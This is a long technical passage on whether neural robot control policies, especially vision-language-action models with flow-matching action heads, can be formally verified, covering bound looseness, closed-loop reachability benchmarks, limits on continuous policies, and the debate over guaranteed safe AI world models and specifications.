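An action head that starts from noise gives the verifier another input to cover. For a robot with two arms and seven values per arm, a chunk of 50 actions needs 700 random numbers. They follow a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so no finite box contains every possible draw. If the verifier covers four standard deviations on each side, about 4 percent of chunks will contain a number outside the box. Covering six reduces that to about one chunk in 700,000, but a wider box gives looser bounds. Developers could also clip the noise before it enters the network, so that the robot never uses a value outside the range the proof covers.

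Different noise values can also lead to very different actions. Suppose the arm can pass a vase on either side, and the noise determines which. Both paths are safe, but a box that contains both also contains the path through the vase. The verifier can't prove safety until it splits the noise into parts that each lead to one side, and with 700 dimensions it may need a great many parts.

### Repeated denoising

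A flow-matching head turns noise into an action over several steps. *Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) writes one step as

z(t − Δ) = z(t) − Δ · v(z(t), t | s)

Here, s is what the policy has observed, v is the network, and z starts as noise at t = 1 and becomes an action at t = 0. Every step uses the same network, so more steps add no parameters, but the verifier has to go through the network once per step. If 30 ReLUs can be either active or inactive in one pass, they allow about a billion cases. Ten passes have 300 such ReLUs and up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

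The formula also contains z(t) twice, once on its own and once inside v. If a verifier treats the two as independent, the range it computes widens at every step, even if the actual values move closer together. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by recording how both depend on the same original inputs. Its method still accumulates error at each ReLU that can switch on or off.

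### How errors grow in a closed loop

So far the verifier has bounded one action chunk. To cover a whole run, it computes reachable sets. The reachable set at step t contains every state that the robot and its surroundings could be in after t steps, given a set of starting states and a range of disturbances. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the run is safe.

Verifiers can rarely compute the exact set of states a robot can reach at each step, so they enclose it in a simpler, larger set. The calculation for the next step starts from that larger set, including the states the robot can't reach, and adds more error.

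The speed controller from the earlier sections shows how quickly this can make a proof fail. The controller sets the speed to v = max(0, d − 0.5). Suppose it does so ten times a second, so that each step changes the distance from d to d − 0.1v. The robot starts between 1 and 1.2 metres from an obstacle, slows down as it approaches, and never gets closer than 0.5 metres. After two seconds, its true distance is between 0.56 and 0.59 metres.

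An interval verifier computes speeds between 0.5 and 0.7 for the first step. It then combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, although the robot moves slowest when it is closest. The resulting distance range is 0.93 to 1.15 metres, wider than the true range of 0.95 to 1.13. After 20 steps, the computed range is −0.02 to 0.97 metres, which includes a collision, so the proof fails even though the controller is safe.

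Linear bounds solve the problem here because they represent how speed depends on distance. When the control loop also includes attention, images and noise, some error remains at every step.

A VLA's loop also contains much more computation. A robot that works for 60 seconds at 50 commands a second executes 3,000 commands. If it executes 25 commands from each chunk, as π0.7 can, the policy runs 120 times. With 10 denoising steps per chunk, a proof about the run has to link 120 passes through the backbone and 1,200 passes through the action head. Between one chunk and the next, it also has to account for the physical effects of 25 commands and a new set of camera images.

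A policy that planned every command separately would need 3,000 backbone passes, and chunking reduces that number. But chunking also leaves the robot without correction from its cameras for half a second, during which any uncertainty about the cup or a nearby hand can grow. Soh and Lim show that the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of making progress at each step, so the risk of failure also compounds over a run.

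### What closed-loop verification achieves today

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, has a category for neural networks that control physical systems. In the latest report, from July 2026, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. They receive no more than 12 numbers, such as positions and speeds, and use no cameras. These are some of the results:

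| System | State variables | Controller | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s, 50 steps | All four tools proved it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | Two tools proved the standard controller |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s, 50 steps | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s, 40 steps | No tool proved it |
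| Pole balancing on a cart | 4 | At most 1,000 neurons | 10 s, 500 steps | One tool proved it for a smaller starting set |

The pole-balancing controller runs at 50 commands a second, the same rate as the robot in the example above. CORA, the tool that succeeded, had to shrink the starting set to 40 percent of its width in each of four dimensions, leaving less than 3 percent of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the bounds more conservative.

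On the docking problem, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time". The organisers attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, which makes the permitted speed a nonlinear function of distance. Another tool, JuliaReach, could prove that the rule held when the range of starting speeds was halved, so the size of the starting set also matters.

The organisers used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same cases. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

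Researchers have gone further with cameras, though for very simple systems. Akinwande and colleagues verified the braking car over 238 steps, or about 12 seconds. The car's state consists of its distance and speed, and its camera images are greyscale and 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 38 percent of the cells undecided.

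The complete analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours, or about six weeks on one GPU. More than half of the safe cells also needed a backward analysis, which starts from the collision and finds the earlier states that could lead to it. For colour images, the researchers had decided more than 80 percent of the cells after 550 GPU-hours and estimated that the rest would bring the total to about 3,600. All these results are for a car with a learned model in place of its camera.

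The pole-balancing controller runs 500 times and the braking controller 238 times, so tools have already handled more passes than the backbone's 120 in the example. However, those controllers are tiny, and their physical systems have only two or four state variables. Describing a kitchen with a robot, a cup, running water and people takes many more.

### Choosing an architecture that suits the verifier

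Developers can respond to these problems by changing the policy. An action head that needs only one denoising step, such as the one *Simple Flow Gradient* describes, would reduce the 1,200 action-head passes in the example to 120.

Training can also keep a network's bounds narrow. ARCH-COMP tested this on a robot that must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one whose training included whole sets of inputs. Both controllers avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, so the faster verification came with no visible loss of performance on this simple task.

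Other changes have had drawbacks. In the braking study, the small convolutional and attention networks were equally accurate, with an average error of 38 centimetres. The larger attention network cut the error to 17 centimetres, but far fewer cells could be verified within the same budget. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a global limit on how strongly a transformer's output can react to its input also reduces capability too much, because it prevents attention from focusing sharply on the tokens that matter.

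Xie and Alanwar recommend memory updates that fit the verifier's boxes. The boxes don't wrap if each number in memory is only shrunk by its own factor before a new input is added. The existing designs Mamba and minGRU work this way. The researchers trained small models to keep their guarantees however many times a stretch of text repeats. On one task, the minGRU models stayed above 80 percent accuracy in every training run, while Mamba fell below 78 percent in two of three.

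Huang and colleagues ran the closest test for robot policies, using a simulated robot arm with two cameras. A fixed image network turns the pictures into 1,024 numbers, another layer compresses these to 32, and a small flow-matching network with a single denoising step turns those into ten actions. They wanted to limit how much the actions change if a camera turns by up to one degree and shifts by up to one millimetre in each direction, so they replaced components that verifiers bound poorly and penalised wide output ranges during training.

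The verifier's range was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change an attack could find. With three other training methods, it was more than 500 times as wide. A factor of 16 is still loose, but the bound might be useful.

The penalty had a mixed effect on the robot's skill. Across ten household tasks with the cameras in their normal position, average success was 59 percent with the penalty and 67 percent when training used altered images without it. With the penalty, the rate fell from 60 to 30 percent on one task and rose from 42 to 68 percent on another. Huang and colleagues emphasise a different measure, which requires a policy to succeed at least 85 percent of the time both with and without camera shifts. The version with the penalty met that standard on three tasks, and the version without it on one. Each success rate comes from 50 runs of a single trained policy, so small differences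 mean little.

The calculation also starts from the 32 numbers and leaves out the image network. The researchers used samples to estimate how far a camera shift moves those numbers, and the resulting box covered 76 to 100 percent of the test cases, depending on the training run. When they skipped the compression and used all 1,024 numbers, the policy no longer performed its task well enough.

If π0.7 used this design, all the information its action head needs about the scene and the instruction would have to pass through a similarly narrow channel. Huang and colleagues trained a separate compression layer for each task, but a VLA would need one that works for any instruction.

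## Can a policy that generates continuous actions avoid invalid ones entirely?

Soh and Lim show that one common kind of policy sometimes commands an invalid action. No sound verifier, however fast or precise, can prove that such a policy never does. This differs from the obstacles in the previous section, which make true properties hard to prove.

Soh and Lim's main results apply to action heads that turn random noise into an action through a continuous function, so that a small enough change in the noise causes only a small change in the action. Flow matching and diffusion both work this way. Soh and Lim also assume that the head receives the exact state of the scene, so better cameras would not change their conclusions. More training data or parameters would not change them either, as long as the assumptions still hold.

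### Two safe routes with a gap between them

In the previous section's vase example, the forbidden path between the two safe routes came only from the verifier's crude box. But a continuous head that uses both routes does sometimes generate such paths.

If one noise value sends the arm left and another sends it right, moving gradually from the first to the second changes the action gradually too. The safe routes on the left aren't connected to those on the right, so some noise value in between produces a forbidden action. Noise values close to it do too, since a path through the middle of the vase still hits the vase after a tiny change. Normally distributed noise has a probability above zero of landing among these values.

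The argument relies on numbers being continuous. A computer rounds them, so a very thin band of bad noise could in principle fall between two values the computer can represent. In practice, it therefore matters how thin the band can be.

### How often the policy lands in the gap

The answer depends on two quantities. W is half the distance between the two groups of safe actions, with everything in between forbidden. L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that the action can change per unit of change in the noise. For any number of separate groups, or modes, Soh and Lim prove that the probability H of an invalid action satisfies

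H ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ] − q

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The limit L only has to hold for noise within some chosen radius. The probability that the noise falls within that radius and produces mode i is pᵢ, and the probability that it falls outside is q.

If L holds everywhere, q disappears. With two equally likely modes, each pᵢ equals (1 − H)/2, and solving for H gives

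H ≥ 1 − 2Φ(−W/L)

When the noise is a single number, negative values send the arm left and positive values send it right. The action has to cross a gap of width 2W and can change by at most L per unit of noise, so the crossing takes up at least the interval from −W/L to W/L. The bound is the probability that the noise falls in that interval. With more noise dimensions, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the normal distribution, shows that no other way of mapping noise to actions makes this probability smaller.

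Suppose the gap is 20 centimetres wide and the arm's sideways position changes by at most one metre per unit of noise. Then W/L is 0.1, and at least 8 percent of actions are invalid. If the position can change by up to ten metres per unit of noise, W/L is 0.01 and the bound falls to 0.8 percent. The bound rises with more modes, reaching 12 percent for four equally likely modes when W/L is 0.1. It falls when one mode is rare. With two modes, it drops from 8 percent to 0.7 percent if the arm goes right only 1 percent of the time.

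However, L can be very large. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, had already proved bounds of this kind for generative models in general. They also trained several models to imitate numbers drawn from two well-separated bell curves. A diffusion model put few samples between the curves, even though its network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. Salmona and colleagues think this is probably because the network runs many times per sample, so the constant for the whole process can be much larger than for a single pass.

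In the vase example, five steps that each stretch differences sixfold could raise L to about 7,800 metres per unit of noise, which would make the bound about one in 100,000. But a head that steep is hard to verify, because noise values only 0.00003 apart could send the arm to opposite sides of the vase. A verifier would have to divide the noise into extremely small pieces near the boundary.

Soh and Lim tested the theory on small diffusion and flow-matching models whose actions were points in a plane. The safe actions formed horizontal strips with forbidden gaps between them. Although the training data contained only safe points, both kinds of model also generated points in the gaps. The share of invalid points rose roughly in line with the number of strips, and it grew with the ratio of W to the estimated L. The experiments support the mechanism, but they can't show how often a robot policy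 encounters such a gap.

### Do trained policies use both routes?

The theorem applies only if the policy uses both routes in the same situation. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (*Much Ado About Noising*, 2025) looked for this behaviour in flow-matching policies and mostly didn't find it. In the Push-T benchmark, a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The researchers placed the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, where left and right are equally good, and sampled many actions from different noise. All of them went to the same side. Two other tasks, one in a simulated kitchen and one requiring precise insertion, also produced a single cluster of actions.

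They then replaced each action with the average of 64 samples. For a policy that goes left half the time and right half the time, the average would point at the vase. Success rates barely changed:

| Task | Noise set to zero | Random noise | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang (insertion) | 78% | 80% | 76% |

Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. A camera image or a list of joint positions has so many dimensions that the training set rarely contains two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. The policy can therefore learn to go left from one position and right from a slightly different one. In the kitchen task, policies without randomness completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow-matching policies did.

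This weakens the topological barrier as an explanation of failures on these benchmarks, but it doesn't remove the barrier to a proof about every input. The same argument applies to observations. If the robot's starting position shifts gradually from one where the policy goes left to one where it goes right, and the vase separates the routes throughout, a continuous policy has to choose a forbidden action at some position in between. The robot may almost never start exactly there, so tests could miss the problem, but a proof that covers all starting positions would have to account for it.

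How often a VLA uses several modes at once is also an open question. A VLA learns from many operators who do the same job in different ways, but Pan and colleagues examined the spread of actions in policies trained on single tasks and left multi-task training to future work.

### Tasks with tight tolerances

Contact tasks pose a different problem because the valid actions may form a connected but extremely thin set. Soh and Lim's example is a gripper that grasps a mug from the side. They describe a grasp with seven numbers: three for position, two for tilt and two for the direction the gripper faces. A good grasp leaves only two free choices, the angle around the mug and the height. Everything else has to match within a tolerance δ.

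The valid grasps therefore form a two-dimensional surface that is only about δ thick in the other five directions. Halving the tolerance shrinks their volume by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, so the head has to pack its actions about 32 times as densely to keep its success rate. For an action with d numbers and k free choices, and a small enough δ, the general bound is

success ≤ C · δᵈ⁻ᵏ · p_max

where p_max is the highest probability density near the surface and C depends on the surface's shape.

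Soh and Lim describe three possible outcomes. The head can fold, so that many noise values lead to the same action. It can collapse, mapping a large region of noise to a tiny region of actions. If it does neither well enough, it produces invalid actions. An ideal flow-matching head can't fold, because each of its steps is reversible, so it can avoid invalid actions only by collapsing.

This barrier is weaker than the topological one because a head that squeezes hard enough could in principle keep every action within tolerance, though tighter tolerances require more squeezing. Repeated refinement makes this more achievable by spreading the squeezing over many steps. If no step can shrink any direction by more than half, halving the tolerance in the mug example raises the minimum number of steps by less than one. When Soh and Lim trained diffusion and flow-matching models on artificial grasps,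 the share of invalid grasps rose sharply as the tolerance tightened. With more refinement steps, each step had to squeeze less.

Pan and colleagues' benchmark results fit this account. Flow-matching policies beat policies that predict one action directly by more than 5 percent on only a handful of 28 benchmarks, mainly tasks that demand high precision. A simpler policy with two refinement steps and no noise at run time did about as well as flow matching with nine steps. Refinement seems to matter more than the ability to represent several possible actions, although refinement only worked when training included noise.

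### Long tasks

A household task takes many decisions. Soh and Lim count a decision as progress if the action is valid and the robot can still reach the goal in the time left. If each decision has at most a γ chance of being progress, a run of T decisions succeeds with probability at most γᵀ. For 100 decisions, this limit is 37 percent at γ = 0.99 and 90 percent at γ = 0.999.

A missed grasp still counts as progress if the robot has time to try again, because the goal remains within reach. The success rate of single attempts is therefore the wrong value for γ. Suppose a task needs ten grasps and each attempt independently works 90 percent of the time. Without retries, the robot completes 35 percent of runs. One retry per grasp raises this to 90 percent, and two raise it to 99 percent.

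But retries can't undo damage. If every action chunk has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking something, regardless of what happened before, an hour with 7,200 chunks has about a 51 percent chance of at least one breakage. Longer chunks mean fewer decisions, but each decision is harder to get right, so Soh and Lim expect an intermediate length to work best.

Another idea is to generate many complete plans and use a checker to choose one. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 decisions, at most one plan in 23,000 succeeds. If the checker accepts every good plan but also one in 1,000 bad plans, about 23 of every 24 plans it accepts will be bad. Checking partial plans works better, because one early collision rules out every plan that starts the same way. If each round of checks multiplies the share of good plans by a constant factor, the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the length of the task.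 The checker's errors still add up over those rounds.

### When errors make further errors

The horizon bound takes the quality of each decision as given. In a closed loop, an early mistake can also make later decisions worse, because it leads the robot into situations that its training demonstrations never covered. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied how severe this compounding error can get when a policy learns only from an expert's demonstrations.

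Earlier work had shown that when a learner chooses from a finite list, such as words or chess moves, the error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. Those results assume that the learner usually makes exactly the same choice as the expert. With continuous actions it almost never does, because a joint angle can be very close to the expert's and still be slightly off.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some control problems, a learned policy's error in use over T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times its error on the demonstrations, up to a cap. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The error can grow this much even though the expert acts smoothly and the physical system is stable, so disturbances die out on their own. The theorem covers smooth policies that look only at the current state and whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on that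 state.

The proof uses two worlds that look identical in the demonstrations because the expert never strays sideways in either. In one version, when a learner copies the demonstrated behaviour, each step multiplies a small sideways error by 1.2 + a in the first world and by −0.95 + a in the second, where a is the learner's reaction to the error. Left alone, the first world would be stable, but copying the expert cancels the effect that keeps it stable. The expert uses a = −1.2 in the first world and a = 0.95 in the second, which removes the error in one step. The demonstrations don't distinguish the two worlds, so the learner must use the same value of a in both. Since the two multipliers differ by 2.15, at least one has a magnitude of 1.075 or more. In that world, the error grows more than a thousandfold in 100 steps.

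If the physical system can be unstable, the factor becomes 2ᵀ, again up to a cap, and no method that learns only from such demonstrations can avoid it in the worst case. These theorems show that bad problems exist, but not that a particular task, such as washing a cup, is one of them.

Modern policies also violate some of the assumptions. In simulations of the hard but stable system, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain imitation, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the error further. As training went on in these simulations, plain imitation predicted held-out demonstrations better but performed worse in use, so prediction accuracy can mislead developers.

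*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why chunks help. If the system is stable on its own, sufficiently long chunks keep the policy's average error when it runs within a constant factor of its error on demonstrations, however long the task lasts. The policy has to carry out several actions before taking a new observation, since predicting a long chunk and using only its first action doesn't give this bound. A low-level controller that tracks target positions, like the one in π0.7, can provide the stability. π0.7 also carries out many actions per chunk, so its design fits the theory reasonably well.

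However, the controller stabilizes only the arm, not the objects it touches, such as a glass it has nudged toward the edge of the counter. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend randomly disturbing some of the expert's movements during demonstrations while recording the commands the expert intended, so the policy sees how to recover from small errors. Under further smoothness assumptions, this also prevents errors from growing exponentially. The guarantee still covers only average error, so individual runs can go wrong.

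### From the network's output to the robot's movement

Developers can avoid the gap between two safe routes without improving the network. The simplest way is to fix the noise, so that the head produces one action per observation and a verifier no longer has to cover the noise. In tests by Pan and colleagues, setting the noise to zero lowered the success rate by at most two percentage points. Fixing the noise does not remove the gap that appears when the observation changes.

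A policy can also make a discrete choice first, "left" or "right", and then generate a continuous movement for that route. A discrete choice can jump across the gap between the routes, so the topological theorem no longer applies to the combined policy. Soh and Lim cite two existing designs that separate modes this way and perform better, but they note that avoiding invalid actions then depends on whatever makes the choice. For example, if someone has put a second vase on the right, "right" is invalid no matter how well the policy carries it out.

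The theorem also doesn't apply to policies that pick actions from bins, such as RT-2. But if the policy samples bins randomly, it can still choose an invalid action, because softmax gives every bin a probability above zero, including the bins that lead into the vase. Always taking the most likely bin avoids this problem.

Projection replaces an invalid action with the nearest allowed one, and a runtime safety filter corrects actions in a similar but more general way. The theorem about the raw output still holds, but the motors need never receive a forbidden command. For the mug, a developer could let the network choose only the angle and the height and calculate the other five numbers from them. The network then no longer faces the precision barrier, provided that the robot knows where the mug is. Very short movements also help, because a chunk that heads for the middle of the vase may be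 harmless for its first half second, and the next chunk can still turn aside.

The limits on long tasks are harder to remove through engineering because they concern the whole closed loop. A filter that makes every action valid would remove the breakages in the hourly calculation, but the robot could still stall in front of the vase or run out of time. Errors can also compound when every action is valid, unless the system is stable or the training data include recoveries.

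Projection and filtering require information about which actions are allowed in the current scene, and the policy doesn't supply it. In a kitchen, the allowed actions depend on where the vase is, whether it is full and whether a child is about to reach for it.

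## Can safe behaviour in an open environment be stated precisely enough to prove?

Even if a verifier could settle any question about a network with 5 billion parameters in one second, someone would still have to write the specification and, for a proof about a whole run, a model of the surroundings. Nobody knows how to write either one completely for a robot in a kitchen.

### A rule about distances and a rule about a glass

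Some rules are easy to write. Take a mobile robot with n forward-facing range sensors and the rule "do not move forward if an obstacle is within 0.3 metres". If r₁ to rₙ are the readings in metres and v is the forward speed, the rule becomes

min(r₁, …, rₙ) ≤ 0.3 ⇒ v ≤ 0

Every symbol in the rule stands for a number that the network receives or produces, so engineers can run a verifier on it immediately. Corsi and colleagues use rules of this kind for their small safety network. The rule has gaps because an optical sensor's beam can pass through a glass door, but engineers can test the sensor separately.

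A first attempt to state the rule "do not leave a glass near the table edge" in physical quantities might require the base of a glass to be at least 5 centimetres from the edge whenever the gripper releases it. This does not settle whether a plastic beaker counts as a glass, whether the robot may set a glass down at the edge for a second to change its grip, or whether it must move a glass that was already there when it arrived. People can decide these questions, and the result is a formula about positions.

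But a VLA receives pixels, not positions, and nobody has a formula that picks out the images with a glass near an edge. In practice, engineers would use another trained network to identify them, such as an object detector. If the specification relies on the detector, a proof shows only that the policy never leaves a glass where the detector would classify it as near an edge. When the detector misses a clear glass on a pale table, the policy can leave it anywhere and still satisfy the specification. Proving the detector correct would require the missing formula.

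The set of inputs is just as hard to define. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to model mathematically the range of real images a system might encounter. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), a report on an expert seminar, still lists constructing formal specifications as an open problem.

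One project at that seminar used language models to extract specifications from traffic rules and accident reports. This suits cars, because legislators have already written down much of what drivers must do, but no comparable rulebook covers how a kitchen robot should handle glasses. In another talk, Ruzica Piskac of Yale University argued that legal, policy and ethical considerations often make it hard to formalise properties in advance. Piskac's method is to examine a decision afterwards by computing what the system would have done if some of its inputs had been different. This can help to assign responsibility for a broken glass, but it doesn't prevent the breakage.

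### Why robustness to pixel changes is not physical safety

Researchers who verify image networks usually avoid the problem of definition by proving local robustness. For a policy π that always gives the same action for the same image x, the property is

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i ⇒ ‖π(x′) − π(x)‖ ≤ δ

If no pixel in image x changes by more than ε, the action changes by at most δ. This robustness property needs no definition of a glass because it only compares the policy's output on x with its output on nearly identical images. For the same reason, it doesn't establish that any of those outputs is safe. A policy that responds to x by sweeping a glass off the table can still be proved robust if it does much the same for every nearby image.

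A safe policy can also fail the test. If a tiny change in the image makes the arm pass a vase on the right instead of the left, the action changes a lot, but both movements are harmless. Sometimes a small change in the pixels should change the action. A clear glass on a white counter may alter the image by only a few brightness levels. A policy robust to changes of that size has to move the arm almost as it would if the glass weren't there.

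Zheng and colleagues report a similar finding in medical diagnosis, where Tevfik Bultan of the University of California, Santa Barbara, analysed image classifiers and found that neither accuracy nor robustness always tracked risk. Robustness proofs are still useful against camera noise, or against an attacker who makes small changes to the image, as long as the robot's action on the original image was safe.

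### Replacing the camera with a network

A proof about where the glass ends up has to connect the physical state to the policy's camera images. With s for the state, P for the camera, C for the controller and f for the physics, one step of the closed loop is

s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t))))

For a simple machine, f comes from textbook mechanics. Researchers replace P with a network trained to imitate the camera, as in the braking-car study.

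Katz, Corso and colleagues did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's state and some random numbers and produces a plausible camera image. They joined the generator to the controller to form a single network with only a few inputs, which existing closed-loop tools can handle. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues also measured how well it captures the range of plausible images.

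The bounds from this method can be very loose. Cai, Fan and Bak tightened them in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) by treating the physics as an extra network layer, so the verifier could bound a whole control step at once. They tested this on systems including emergency braking for a car.

Geng and colleagues traced much of the remaining looseness to the generator's random numbers. These numbers have no physical meaning, so the verifier has to cover their full range, which includes images that the camera would never record. The researchers instead use what they call a deterministic world model, which produces exactly one image for each state.

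They also trained the network to be accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller. They covered small patches of each image, measured how much the controller's action changed, and gave the influential pixels more weight. A second part of the training objective penalised any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and real images. The network can therefore generate an inaccurate background as long as the background doesn't affect the controller's action.

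The researchers compared the two kinds of camera model on four systems, each over 20 control steps. For every rule, they computed a range for the safety margin, a number that is negative if a run breaks the rule. In a second experiment, they measured how much of the set of starting states remained undecided after a fixed computing time of 400 or 800 seconds:

| System | Rule | Margin range, compared with the GAN | Starting states undecided |
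|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Pole stays within 12 degrees | 69 times narrower | 8% |
| Car in a valley | Car reaches the hilltop | 1.9 times narrower | 1% |
| Pendulum | Angle falls to 0.15 radians or less | 1.9 times narrower | 4% |
| Braking car | No collision, and a stop within 3.5 metres of the car ahead | 3.8 times narrower | 56% |

The sets of reachable states also shrank by factors of 2 to 637. This is progress in tightening the bounds, but the controllers have only about 37,000 parameters and the systems have only two or four state variables.

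Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates hold only for the loop with the learned camera, not for the real system. In their experiments, the simulated states differed from the real ones on average by less than 1 percent of their range for three systems, but by 4.45 percent for the braking car, or about 36 centimetres for a distance that ranges over 8 metres. If a proof shows that the car always stops with 10 centimetres to spare, an error of that size means the real car could still collide. They leave a statistical bound on the difference to future work, and even with one, the claim about the real car would be statistical.

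A kitchen is also harder to model because a deterministic camera model produces one image per state, so anything that can change the image has to be part of the state. For the braking car, the camera model needs only distance and speed. In a kitchen, the state would also have to include the sunlight, the pattern on the tablecloth and whatever else is on the counter. The researchers expect trouble with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

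*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that future agents learn models of their surroundings that tools can analyse formally and whose error can be measured, and that they keep refining these models as they work. This would help a robot in a kitchen that changes slowly. But the error measured in past situations doesn't bound the error in a new one, such as the first time a dog runs in.

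### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a general design for AI systems with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks the AI system's output against both before it takes effect. In the kitchen, the policy would propose a movement, and the robot would carry it out only if the verifier could prove that the consequences were acceptable.

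This design doesn't require anyone to analyse the policy's weights, so the obstacles from network size and attention don't apply. Nora Ammann, who defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees with critics that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. The dispute is about the world model and the specification.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof that the implementation meets the specification can still leave gaps between the specification and what people want, and between the implementation and reality. Hatfield-Dodds argues that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem", because someone now has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather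 put the effort into working out directly what could go wrong.

Ammann also answers Andrew Dickson, a critic whose doubts concern machines in the physical world. No drone or driverless car comes with a proof that it will never crash, although such a proof would be extremely valuable. Engineers verified the onboard software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved that the code was free of certain errors, not that the landing would succeed.

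#### Does the model have to be exact?

Ammann replies that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is sound, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the actual temperature is 20 or 45. Exact data about the starting conditions also matter less, because a range is enough.

The glass example shows both the strength and the drawback of this reply. Suppose the robot may nudge a glass at up to 0.5 metres per second. The glass then slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its initial speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is at least 0.2, the glass slides at most 6.4 centimetres, so a margin of 7 centimetres is enough even if the exact friction is unknown.

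On a wet table, μ might fall to 0.05, and the glass could slide 25 centimetres. An engineer can widen the model to include this, but on a table 60 centimetres wide with two open sides, the permitted strip shrinks to about 9 centimetres, hardly wider than the glass. If the model must also allow for a child who knocks the glass at 2 metres per second, the slide exceeds a metre even on a dry table. The model is then sound but useless, because no position on the table is safe.

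The engineer could instead require only that the robot not make things worse. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's plan from May 2026, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Under this specification, the robot is no longer at fault for every accident involving a child. But to calculate the probability, the model has to predict what the child would do both with and without the robot's action.

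Ammann's best physical example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned entirely in simulation. Its developers couldn't easily model the soft rubber of the bat, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot still beat most people. So simple models of messy contact can be good enough for skilled play. But Ammann notes that the approximation has no certified error bound, so it isn't the kind of model a proof needs.

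#### How much does the specification have to include?

The specification also doesn't need to contain everything people value. In Ammann's reply, it mainly defines states the system must not enter, with a separate requirement for the task. The task requirement is necessary because a robot that never moves satisfies every rule about what it must not do.

Engineers can simplify the specification further with a trusted backup controller. The verifier then checks only whether the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. This replaces a proof about a whole run with a series of short proofs, but it depends on having a safe state to return to. An arm over an empty conveyor can usually stop, but a robot carrying hot oil past a toddler may have no safe option within two steps.

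Some critics also assume that the proposal promises a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe points out that it doesn't, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. The objection about the world model still applies, since the probabilities also come from that model.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build sound models that are precise enough to be useful, or specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. This second argument is weaker. A proof that assumes a friction coefficient of at least 0.2 applies only while the table is dry, and a monitor that detects a sliding glass can signal that the assumption has failed. Even if the warning comes too late to save that glass, it can prevent later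 accidents.

#### What 2025 and 2026 have added

The largest practical test of these ideas is the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, announced that the programme would no longer focus narrowly on controlling physical systems and would instead build general tools for mathematical assurance, including the verification of software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

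Dalrymple's reasons were about timing, not principle. AI was advancing faster than expected, and results come sooner in information technology than in physical engineering. Ammann's 2026 plan still puts cybersecurity first and physical systems later, and it lists "robotics in human environments" as only one of many possible applications. So the programme has not yet produced a counterexample to the critics' main factual point, which is that nobody has produced a comparable proof for a machine in an open environment.

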